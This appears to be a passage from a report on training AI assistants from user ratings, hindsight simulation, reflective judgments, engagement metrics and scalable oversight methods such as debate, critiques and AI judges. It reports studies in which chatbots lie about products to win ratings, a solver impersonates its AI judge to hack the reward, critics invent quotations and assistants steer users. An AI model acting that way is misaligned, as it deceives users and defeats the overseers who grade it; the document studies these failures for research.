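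The comment raised the share of problems resolved from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. An AI judge assessed whether each revision had dealt with the complaint, on the assumption that the complaint was justified. Its verdicts on these real conversations agreed only weakly with a human's.

A second test avoided that assumption. The researchers planted errors in good answers, for instance removing the condition from a database command so that it would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. Simulated user comments raised the large model's repair rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and the small model's from 42.7% to 77.9%. The judge agreed well with human checks in this test.

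AI judges also undervalued users' comments. In the real cases where the large model fixed the problem only when it had the user's comment, a strong AI judge preferred the fixed answer just 34% of the time. A developer who relied on that judge could wrongly conclude that user feedback was useless.

Written complaints contain more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. However, *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of how people give feedback to chatbots, finds that everyday comments often signal dissatisfaction without explaining what to change. Thumbs ratings are also scarce, as Meta's hearts were. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of Cider Chat, an assistant for programmers, rated only about 0.6% of its replies.

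Star ratings track real progress to some extent. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) covers 5,000 rated conversations with an assistant that guides people through recipes and home repairs. High ratings were most strongly associated with how far the user got in the task (correlation 0.26) and whether they started and completed it (0.24). These correlations are weak, and people who like an assistant may simply keep going for longer. But ratings did rise with progress, which is close to actual help, in tasks where a confusing instruction soon causes trouble.

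Code allows similarly quick checks, but they cover only part of the work. For example, Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved faulty programs. In a trial by the research organisation METR, experienced developers were wrong even about whether AI had saved them time.

### Thumbs-down and thumbs-up

Don-Yehiya and colleagues left out praise, so their results don't show that complaints are more informative. There is still reason to expect this, because a thumbs-down may mean that the user found a fault, while a thumbs-up can mean either that the answer was good or that the user missed what was wrong with it.

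Suppose 80% of an assistant's answers are good. Users give a thumbs-down to bad answers when they notice the fault, and to some good answers they dislike. They give everything else a thumbs-up.

| Bad answers whose fault users notice | Good answers that users dislike | Good answers among thumbs-up | Bad answers among thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 88% | 71% |
| 10% | 5% | 81% | 33% |
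| 10% | 30% | 76% | 8% |

In the first row, which resembles a task that users can check quickly, a thumbs-up raises the chance that the answer was good only from 80% to 88%, while a thumbs-down raises the chance that it was bad from 20% to 71%. When users notice fewer faults, as in the second row, the developer learns almost nothing from a thumbs-up, but a thumbs-down is still useful.

The third row is more like the conflicts that Cheng and colleagues studied, where a good answer may be unwelcome. Only 8% of the answers with a thumbs-down are bad, compared with 20% of all answers, so a thumbs-down in this row is evidence that the answer was good. This happens whenever users are more likely to reject a good answer than a bad one. A developer could reasonably give a thumbs-down more weight than a thumbs-up for a recipe or a code edit, but the same rule would penalise honest advice about a quarrel.

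## Asking for the rating later or after reflection

A user may give honest advice about a quarrel a thumbs-down that evening but be grateful for it a month later, once the two people are speaking again. A developer could therefore replace immediate ratings with delayed ratings, which users give after seeing how the advice turned out. A related idea is to train on deliberative judgment, the verdict a person would reach after long thought and research.

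### Simulating what follows from the advice

Real outcomes arrive slowly, and it is hard to justify letting people act on bad advice so that they can rate it afterwards. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulate the outcomes instead.

In the main setting, a shopper asks a chatbot about three products and has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see a table of prices and features, but the shopper has to ask about them. After the conversation, the shopper buys one of the products or nothing. Another language model, called the world model, simulates what happens next, for instance that the new television turns out not to have 8K. A rater compares two such episodes only after this simulation, and chooses the better one. The chatbot is then trained on these choices in the usual way, through a reward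 model or DPO.

For comparison, Liang and colleagues trained other chatbots on judgments that the rater made as soon as the conversation ended. Llama-3.1-70B played the shopper, the world model and the rater. The chatbots were smaller Llama models, trained on 10,000 comparisons for each kind of advice.

A false claim about 8K can raise an immediate rating through the belief error $e$. But the world model simulates how a purchase performs without the conversation as input, so the claim can't improve the simulated television.

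Liang and colleagues scored true benefit separately from satisfaction. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid, so paying £500 when a suitable product was available for £400 scores 0.8.

With immediate ratings, simulated satisfaction rose throughout training while true benefit fell below zero, so shoppers would on average have been better off buying nothing. In one example, the chatbot told a shopper that two televisions had 8K when none of the televisions did. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and true benefit rose together, and the chatbot told the shopper that none of the televisions had 8K. Liang and colleagues found much the same pattern when the chatbot recommended restaurants or university courses.

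They then recruited 200 people to shop with one chatbot or the other. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and those who had bought something could return it.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
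| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

Before they learned the outcome, participants liked the two chatbots almost equally, so an A/B test on those ratings would not have shown that the hindsight version was better. Immediate ratings of the hindsight version also correlated with true benefit, while those of the other chatbot showed no significant correlation. This suggests that ordinary ratings become more informative once an assistant stops making false claims.

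The training also had a modest effect beyond shopping. On a public set of tests for made-up facts, the original model averaged 0.44, compared with 0.50 after training with hindsight and 0.43 after training on immediate ratings.

### Where simulated hindsight can fail

Participants who bought nothing learned nothing more about the products. If the chatbot wrongly says that no television has 8K, the shopper leaves without one and scores 0 when a score of up to 1 was possible, but doesn't find out that the claim was false. The shopper may even admire the chatbot's honesty. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant similarly learned to talk users out of trips after a failed search.

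Liang and colleagues also simulated "oracle hindsight", in which the rater gets full information about the outcome. This would expose the lie about the televisions, because a shop has a table with the correct facts. But nobody has a record of how a job the user turned down or a marriage they left would have gone.

The world model can also be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that its mistakes give the assistant no reason to mislead, because they don't depend on what it tells the user. But the assistant can still steer users towards options that the world model overrates. Suppose a savings account is worth 2 points to a user and the world model predicts 2, while a speculative investment is worth 0 and the world model predicts 3. The assistant then gets a higher reward for recommending the investment, and it can do so without saying anything false. This problem hardly arises when the world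 model can look up the answer, such as whether a television has 8K, but it would matter much more for financial or personal advice, where the world model can only estimate the outcome.

### Waiting for real outcomes

Some products already collect a kind of delayed rating. Cursor tracks whether a programmer keeps an edit, which requires no extra work and captures faults that the programmer discovers later. Most advice leaves no similar record, so the assistant's developer has to ask users afterward.

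Few people would answer a later request for a rating, since users rarely rate replies even when the buttons are in front of them. According to the non-profit Partnership on AI, designers of recommender systems (programs that choose what to show each user) moved from star ratings to clicks and purchases partly because it was hard to get people to rate everything they read or watched.

The users who answer may also differ from those who don't. Suppose half of 1,000 users were glad of some advice and half regretted it. A month later, 10% of the glad users answer a follow-up question, compared with 2% of the others, many of whom have stopped using the product. The developer receives 50 good ratings and 10 bad ones, and concludes that 83% of users were glad. A version of the assistant that drives disappointed users away could therefore get better ratings than one that keeps them.

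Delayed ratings are also harder to attribute to a particular answer. By the time a user rates a month of help, they may have had fifty conversations, changed jobs and been ill. Suppose a better answer would have raised an immediate rating by one point but raises the monthly rating by only a tenth of a point. The number of ratings needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so if both kinds of rating are equally noisy, the developer needs a hundred times as many monthly ratings. Asking about one piece of advice would help, provided the user still remembers it.

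Even when no outcome is known by then, a later rating should reflect less of the assistant's influence, because persuasion fades over the following months, as Hackenburg and colleagues found. But few developers would wait that long, and someone who talks to an assistant every day may be influenced again each time.

People also don't correct all their false beliefs over time. Someone who has come to believe a conspiracy theory, like some of the Claude users described earlier, may never find evidence against it that they accept, so their delayed rating could be as favourable as an immediate one.

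### What users would endorse on reflection

Raters could catch some mistakes by thinking longer, without waiting to see the consequences. Christiano (2016), in *Optimizing the news feed*, applied this idea to social media, where people often click on posts that they later wish they hadn't read. He proposed that a site choose posts by what users would endorse on reflection. It would ask people for considered judgments about a sample of posts, train a model to predict those judgments, and use the predictions to rank the rest. Posts that people click on but later regret reading would then rank low.

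Vendrov and Nixon make a similar case for recommender systems in general. They think these systems should aim at what users would want if they had more information and more time to deliberate. They also want this to require little effort from users, since almost nobody uses the detailed controls that sites already offer.

The plan depends on predicting careful judgments without collecting many of them. A student might need five hours of fact-checking to find the errors in an online lecture, so collecting millions of such judgments is impractical. But the student can give a first impression in 30 seconds. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, tested whether many quick judgments and a few slow ones could be enough to predict the rest of the slow ones.

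They collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 volunteers on two tasks. In one, participants answered estimation questions, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, without looking anything up. In the other, participants judged whether statements by American politicians and journalists were true and could search the web. Each person gave a probability, then could revise it twice. For the estimates, they had 15 seconds at first, then another 60 and another 180. For the political statements, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

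The researchers trained several programs to predict the final answers. They also hid most of the slow answers from the programs to imitate a developer who can collect only a few. The table gives the average squared error, so lower is better.

| Prediction method | Estimates, all slow answers | Estimates, 3% of slow answers | Politics, all slow answers | Politics, 3% of slow answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
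| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Pool everyone's answers to the question | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Neural network with profiles of users and questions | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Predict the correct answer with certainty | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |

Pooling everyone's answers gave 29% less error than always guessing 50% for estimates, and 10% less for political statements. With only 3% of the slow answers, the reductions were still 17% and 7%, so quick judgments helped. But these gains are small, and Evans and colleagues call their own dataset problematic.

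They give three reasons for the difficulty. The slow answers weren't very different from the fast ones, because a few extra minutes often didn't get people much further. Differences between people were hard to tell from noise, since half the participants answered five questions or fewer in each task. And with fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the programs couldn't learn to tell from a question's wording whether people would find it hard.

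The last problem matters most for an assistant. The pooling method ignores the question's wording and works only if other people have already judged the same question, but an assistant writes a new answer almost every time. Language models have become far better at reading questions since 2018, so this part of the result is probably out of date, but careful judgments are still expensive to collect. Evans and colleagues also asked researchers how useful particular machine-learning papers were for their own work, which is closer to judging an assistant's advice, but too few volunteers took part to make the data usable.

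The bottom row of the table shows a problem with using people's slow answers as the target. Predicting the truth matched those answers less well than always predicting 50%, because people were often still unsure or wrong when time ran out. A model that predicted such judgments perfectly would reproduce those mistakes. Judgments made after six minutes with a search engine also fall far short of the informed standards that define true benefit.

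Nobody in the study was trying to influence the quick judgments. If a developer trains an assistant on a predictor that relies on them, the assistant can earn more reward by making a good first impression, and quick judgments may stop predicting slow ones. The developer would have to keep buying new slow judgments of the latest model's answers. The raters would also need sources other than the assistant, or they could reason carefully from something false that it told them.

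### When more use means less welfare

Platforms have long relied on usage data, which they can collect without asking users anything. *Better Feeds* (2025), a report by an expert group at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, criticises some platforms for putting predicted clicks and likes ahead of stronger signs of long-term value. The usual explanation is that platforms want advertising money, but Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a platform that wants only to make its users happy can do the same.

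In their example, a party guest absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of crisps. A kind host who takes this as a sign of enjoyment will refill the bowl, although the guest may be hoping that somebody takes it away. In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and only the reflective self's preferences count. After each item, the impulsive self wants another with probability $p$, in which case the user carries on automatically. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue. It stops benefiting after a while, and $q$ is the probability after each item that it still wants more.

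Let $v$ be the average value of an item while the reflective self is interested, and let $W$ be the value of spending that time elsewhere. If the user visits at all, the expected benefit $S$ and the expected number of items $T$ are

$$S = \frac{v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p} \qquad\qquad T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The user gains during the stretch that the reflective self wants, which lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average. They then lose $W$ on each of the $p/(1-p)$ items that the impulsive self adds. If $S$ would be negative, the reflective self keeps the user away entirely. With $v = 2$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.8$, making the content harder to put down has these effects:

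| Chance of an impulsive "one more" ($p$) | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

A platform that measures only the middle column will keep raising $p$ until the user gains nothing from the visit. If it raises $p$ any further, its most engaged user suddenly quits. Raising $q$ or $v$ instead would benefit the user, but the rise in session length could look the same.

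More engagement can benefit users even when content appeals to impulse. Suppose items also become more valuable as they become harder to resist, so that $v = 2 + p$. The benefit then rises from 5 to about 6.5 as $p$ approaches 0.55, then falls. Sessions are longest, at about 14.5 items, when the benefit is again zero. A developer could therefore see engagement and welfare rise together in early tests and wrongly conclude that they always do.

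An assistant's equivalent of another crisp might be a tempting offer, at the end of each reply, to explore the subject further. Such offers are often useful, and conversation length alone wouldn't show when they had stopped being useful.

### Retention and long-term satisfaction

Retention, the share of users who come back, seems a better reward because it depends on what users decide on reflection. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, people return only if they expect to benefit. But retention rewards no benefit beyond the minimum needed to bring them back, so a product that maximises use while keeping its users would still leave them with zero net benefit.

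Even that minimum holds only if users estimate the benefit correctly, as the model assumes. If an assistant convinces its users that each visit is worth 2 points more than it is, the users in the example will keep returning until they are viewing 12 items per visit and losing 2 points each time. People may also return for reasons largely unrelated to benefit, such as habit, stored notes or the trouble of switching.

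OpenAI has promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, and surveys could measure this more directly than retention does, since someone who returns daily can still say in a survey that they wish they didn't. But Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values Means Picking the Right Metrics* predicts that optimising for survey answers alone would fail, and recommends combining them with other research on users. It gives Facebook's 2017 changes to its news feed as an example of a platform building measures of well-being into its rankings.

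A longer horizon also gives an assistant more time to change what its users want, as Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob showed. People disagree about how much existing systems do this. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* asks for empirical evidence and points out that introducing someone to a new video channel can make their clicks more predictable without changing their preferences. This is a reasonable objection to claims about current recommenders, but it is less reassuring about an assistant that developers deliberately train for satisfaction months ahead, because slow changes in users' preferences would then count towards its reward.

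### Counting a forecast as a result

A rating can be a bad training signal even when the user's expectations are accurate. People often rate a step highly because of what they expect it to lead to. If the developer counts the expected benefit as already delivered, an assistant can earn reward by repeating the step without ever reaching the goal.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes this as confusing reward with value. Reward is the benefit that arrives now, while value also includes the benefit still to come. For example, Alice may choose vegetables over ice cream because she likes them or because she wants to be healthy. An assistant that assumes she likes them will serve her more vegetables when it could have looked for a healthier ice cream.

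Their main example has three states. In the ordinary state nothing happens, and an agent that tries to leave rarely succeeds. When it does succeed, it reaches an intermediate state and loses 1 point. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, where it receives a large reward and then returns to the ordinary state.

Suppose reaching the goal earns 20 points and the chance of leaving the ordinary state is 1 in 50 per move. A full round then takes 52 moves on average and earns 19 points (20 for the goal minus 1 for the intermediate step), or about 0.37 per move. Now suppose the learned reward gives the intermediate step +1 because people rightly see it as promising. Under the learned reward, a full round earns 21 points, or about 0.40 per move, while staying at the intermediate step earns 1 per move. Training therefore teaches the agent to stay there for ever, which is the worst possible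 result because its true reward is −1 per move.

Marklund and colleagues prove that in this example even a slight confusion of reward with value is enough if the goal is sufficiently valuable and hard to revisit. They also show how ordinary training on human choices can cause this confusion. The standard method assumes that people judge a short stretch of behaviour only by the reward within it. If people also consider where the behaviour leads, the method learns value instead of reward when each comparison covers a single step, and a mixture of the two when comparisons cover longer stretches.

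Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. An agent that learned its reward from human feedback went to the top of the ladder and stayed there, because the learned reward was high for being close to success.

A hypothetical AI therapist shows how the error could affect advice. People with obsessive compulsive disorder may practise resisting a compulsion for a minute, then for gradually longer periods. A reward learned from choices between good therapists' transcripts would probably favour the one-minute exercise, because it is a sensible early step. But the reward ends when a cured patient stops coming, so the therapist could get more reward by repeating the exercise indefinitely. A bonus for retention would make this worse.

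A delayed rating reduces the error because less of the benefit is still to come when the user gives it, but some error will remain for advice whose effects last for years. The developer could also interpret the ratings differently. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes a method that treats each choice as reflecting the sum of the reward so far and the value still expected, then estimates the two separately. An older approach, which Andrew Ng and colleagues published in 1999, adds reward when prospects improve and subtracts it when they worsen. Repeating the one-minute exercise would then earn no reward once it stopped bringing the patient closer to a cure.

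Both remedies need good estimates of what will happen later, and a user whom the assistant has misled can't provide them. There is also little evidence so far that the error matters in practice. The proofs cover a three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say their definition of the error is probably too strict for real settings. They expect a provider who notices the therapist's behaviour to fix it, but another intermediate step could then cause the same problem.

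## Giving the rater help in judging

A developer can also keep the immediate judgment as the reward but help the rater judge better. In the earlier example, a trick stopped increasing the reward once a quarter of users noticed it before rating the answer. Few travellers can spot a false claim about visa rules on their own, but more would if a second AI system pointed it out before they pressed thumbs-up. Hardly any users would read an argument about every answer, so in most proposals for this kind of help, the rater is a paid evaluator or another model. Researchers call the field scalable oversight because they hope the help will improve as the models do.

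### Debate and consultancy

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. The developer takes a question with two possible answers and assigns one to each of two AI debaters, usually copies of the same model. Each debater writes an opening argument, and in the next round reads the other's argument and can attack its mistakes. After a few rounds the judge reads the whole exchange and picks an answer. In training, the winning debater gets the reward.

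If one debater claims that a traveller needs no visa, the other can win by finding the rule that requires one. Debate therefore mainly reduces the belief error $e$. It can also expose hidden work if the opponent can see that work. For example, an opponent with access to the booking assistant's log would have good reason to mention the failed search.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. In many experiments, they assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy. A user who rates an assistant is too, but the rating also teaches the assistant which arguments persuade.

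*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested both procedures with questions about science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. The AI speakers could read and quote the stories, and a program marked whether each quotation appeared in the text. Debate and consultancy both lasted three rounds, with the same limit on total length.

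| Help given to the judge | Accuracy of people | Accuracy of language models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues then made the speakers more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model scored as most likely to convince the judge. More persuasive debaters made the model judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. The consultant result is close to what happens when a developer trains an assistant on its best-rated answers. The debate result depends heavily on the checked quotations because, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge, a debater with the wrong answer could otherwise make up a different plot.

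*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports a broader test with nine sets of questions, including maths, logic, science and problems that include images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges were mostly weaker models. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. When only the debaters could read a source text, most judges also did better with debate than when they answered alone. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, the benefit was small or absent. On these questions, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate than alone, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse.

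Consultancy is easy to beat if the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen. On text questions with no hidden source, it chose correctly 84% of the time. A judge who always agreed would also be right 84% of the time, but would reward wrong answers as much as right ones, so training on those verdicts would not favour right answers. The judges came fairly close to always agreeing, since the consultant convinced them about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In debate, they were slightly worse at accepting right choices and much better at rejecting wrong ones.

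### Whether the truth is easier to defend

Debate gives a useful reward only if true claims are easier to defend than false ones. If judges picked the false side more often than the true one, training would teach debaters to lie.

The early experiments gave this assumption some support. Khan and colleagues found that the same model was more persuasive when it had the right answer, and that this advantage grew as debaters became more persuasive. In the broader test by Kenton and colleagues, every debater did better with the right answer, but on questions without a hidden source, the advantage didn't clearly grow with skill.

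*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports less encouraging results. In conversations with AI persuaders, true and false claims were equally persuasive when people had little confidence in their own answer. False claims did relatively worse only when people were already confident of the truth. People mostly consult an assistant about things they are unsure of, so true claims may have little advantage where people need them most. Arguing for the truth also helped AI persuaders less than human ones, possibly because the AI was more persuasive in general. No opponent was present to refute the false claims, so these results are stronger evidence against consultancy than against debate.

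Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested what happens when one debater uses rhetorical tricks against an opponent. They had language models argue over who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions. In some versions, one side made its case longer, used more jargon, committed logical fallacies or placed information to anchor the judge's opinion. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit.

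The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), though no single trick had a significant effect by itself. The harm depends on how often the side arguing for the truth would win without the tricks. If it normally wins 88% of debates, losing 8.6 points leaves it at about 79%, and training would still favour honesty. If it normally wins 55%, it falls to about 46%, and training would favour lying.

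Liu and colleagues told the models to use these tricks and kept only debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about ordinary debates. They found that people were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story had the same speaking order in every version, so the two stories in which the true side spoke first may have been easier. Only 30% of people who read a manipulated debate could identify the biased side. Those who could were less likely to choose that side, though some may have called it biased because they already disagreed with it.

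*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that debate helped human judges assess unfamiliar scientific and technical developments. About half the judges started with a false belief about their topic, and Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy under consultancy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. However, the debate group started ten points lower, and with roughly a hundred people in each group, the final nine-point gap could easily be due to chance. The study is therefore stronger evidence that debate corrected mistakes than that it left people better informed than consultancy did. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, brought accuracy to 65.3%, but letting the judges discuss the debate among themselves added almost nothing.

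Prior beliefs also affect how much debate helps people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate about disputed COVID-19 claims improved accuracy by 15.2% among people with mainstream beliefs and by 4.7% among sceptics. A user who has just had a persuasive conversation with an assistant may be more like the sceptics, because the debate has to undo a belief the conversation created.

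In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who knew that the AI model advising them was usually right. The 192 participants answered questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language with help from an OpenAI model that was correct 75% of the time. After talking to it, they were right 71% of the time, less often than if they had always accepted its first answer. Reading an argument for each side beforehand did not reliably help overall, but it did help when the model was wrong. In a second study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in those answers even when they were false.

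### AI-written critiques

A single critique may be enough in place of a full debate. The developer can have a model critique the assistant's answer to a question, then show the rater both the answer and the critique. The rater's verdict is the reward. Like debate, this reduces the belief error if the critic finds real faults and the rater recognises them.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested critics on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model wrote an answer and defended it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In three of the five pairs of models tested, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with seeing only the answer's defence, on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the gain came from approving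 fewer wrong answers. Further rounds of argument after the first critique brought no measurable improvement.

In the other two pairs the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the answer less often once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues say. But a developer could check in advance whether the critic is more accurate than the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims.

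Critics also find faults that aren't there. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code but sometimes described problems that didn't exist. False criticism changes the earlier condition for when a trick pays, in which $g$ is the gain from an unnoticed trick, $l$ the loss from a noticed one and $d$ the share of raters who notice. Suppose the critic also turns the rater against a share $h$ of honest answers, which then lose $l$ points as well. The trick earns more than honesty whenever

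$$d < \frac{g + h\,l}{g + l}$$

If $l$ is three times $g$ and a critic discredits 20% of honest answers, 40% of raters must notice the trick to deter it, up from 25%. If the critic is equally convincing against honest and misleading answers, then $h = d$, and the trick raises the expected reward whenever $d$ is below 100%.

### Recursive reward modelling

In 2018 Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people evaluate other assistants. Suppose someone has to rate a long plan for their retirement. One helper checks the arithmetic, another checks the plan against the tax rules, and a third explains what would happen if the person fell ill. The person reads the plan with these reports and rates it, and developers use the rating to train a reward model for the planning assistant. They train the helpers in the same way, on smaller tasks that are easier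 for people to judge. The trained planning assistant can later help people evaluate something harder.

Giving raters reports from AI helpers could reduce errors caused by a lack of time or expertise. But if developers train the helpers on ratings of how useful their reports seem, the helpers will have the same problem as the assistant, because a reassuring report may get a better rating than an accurate one. Suppose a rater receives three reports, each accurate 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are accurate in about 86% of cases. Helpers built from the same model may all miss the same fault, which is worse in one respect because the rater sees no disagreement that would warn of an error.

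Studies of single critiques can't show whether such errors shrink or grow along a chain of helpers. Elasky and colleagues cite one comparison of methods in which weaker systems supervise stronger ones in several steps. Debate succeeded most often for a given difference in skill, but every method did worse as the supervised system became stronger.

### AI judges and written principles

A developer can also replace human raters with a judge model in most of the process. The judge model reads the conversation, the assistant's answer and written instructions, then scores the answer or picks the better of two. The instructions may be a list of principles, as in Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022. Training on such judgments is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

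This should weaken the mood term $m$. The judge doesn't own the business plan the assistant is praising, and it can be given principles that penalise flattery. The assistant also can't raise its reward just by identifying gullible users. But the belief error remains if the judge can't check the facts, and the judge has its own biases. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which strong models agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time but favoured longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own writing. Reward models' scores also tracked people's taste in trivia plans better than the plans' helpfulness.

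Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) show in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* how such tastes can affect training. They trained a Gemini model to solve difficult maths problems, with a smaller Gemini model as the only judge. They knew the correct answers but didn't use them in the reward. The judge's scores kept rising, but the share of correct answers rose at first and then fell.

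The solver had learned to write comments in which it pretended to be the judge. About 90% of its answers included them by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. It also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. During training, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When the judge compared two solutions side by side, the solver learned to exploit the judge even faster.

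Adding a critic helped. Kenton and colleagues trained one model as both solver and critic, with the critic's reward set to 1 minus the solver's. The solver no longer impersonated anyone, and the judge stayed about as good at recognising correct answers for much longer. Peak accuracy with the critic was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the judge alone and 77.3% when correct answers were rewarded directly. The gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more in practice because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

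The critic also caused problems. In early trials it wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. By the end of training it rarely confirmed correct solutions, even when instructed to, because its reward depended on the solver losing. With a weaker judge it invented quotations from the solver's answer, and the judge often believed them. Kenton and colleagues now expect debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also mention a similar experiment by another group in which solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

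Judges don't always respond to good arguments. When Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train a critic, it learned to recognise correct solutions accurately but was slow to learn to convince the judge of them. Carro and colleagues found large differences between AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, from 72.3% to 47.5%. AI judges can still match people on some tasks. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, AI judges were right 69.8% of the time without special preparation and 78.5% when they had humanlike personas, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

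Unlike maths problems, most requests for personal advice have no correct answer. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder in such cases to tell sound reasoning from persuasive or sycophantic argument. Written principles help only if the judge recognises when they apply, and the judge in the veto experiments often didn't notice that the booking assistant was steering people away from their plans.

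Even a judge that applied its principles perfectly might not know what was good for a particular user. Suppose someone asks for help with an email accepting a job far from their elderly parents. The assistant could write the email, or it could first ask whether they have thought about how often they could visit. Principles about respecting people's choices and caring for their long-term welfare could support either response. The question would irritate someone who has spent months on the decision, but it may be the most useful thing the assistant could write to someone acting on impulse. The user knows which case applies, so a developer who replaces user ratings with an AI judge loses some of the information that made those ratings worth collecting. The developer could instruct the judge to go by the user's values, but the judge would have to infer them from a conversation that the assistant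 had already influenced.

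## Measuring what the assistant changed

Ratings, delayed ratings and debate verdicts are all judgments of an answer. A developer could instead measure the result the user wanted help with, such as an exam score, a working program or the time a job took. The benefit is then the user's result with the assistant, $Y_1$, minus the result the same user would have had without it, $Y_0$:

$$b = Y_1 - Y_0$$

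If a student scores 75 with help and would have scored 60 alone, the benefit is 15 points. Nobody can work out the benefit from the 75 alone, because some students would have scored that much anyway. Nor can anyone observe both scores for the same student on the same exam, just as Balepur and colleagues' participants couldn't try both plans for the same question.

### Why the assignment has to be random

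An obvious shortcut is to compare people who use the assistant with people who don't. Suppose the students who choose to use it would have averaged 70 alone, the others average 60, and the assistant adds 2 points. The comparison shows a gain of 12. In general,

$$\underbrace{\bar Y_1^{\text{users}} - \bar Y_0^{\text{others}}}_{\text{observed difference}} = \underbrace{\bar Y_1^{\text{users}} - \bar Y_0^{\text{users}}}_{\text{benefit to users}} + \underbrace{\bar Y_0^{\text{users}} - \bar Y_0^{\text{others}}}_{\text{difference that existed anyway}}$$

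The last term can also be negative. If struggling students are the ones who ask for help, a useful assistant may look harmful. Researchers can adjust for earlier marks, but not for differences they haven't measured, such as how much each student cares about the subject.

If a coin flip decides who gets the assistant, the groups differ only by chance, so the last term is zero on average and tends to shrink as the groups grow. Other methods can give the right answer too, but unlike random assignment, each depends on an assumption about why some people had the assistant and others didn't.

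### METR's trial with experienced developers

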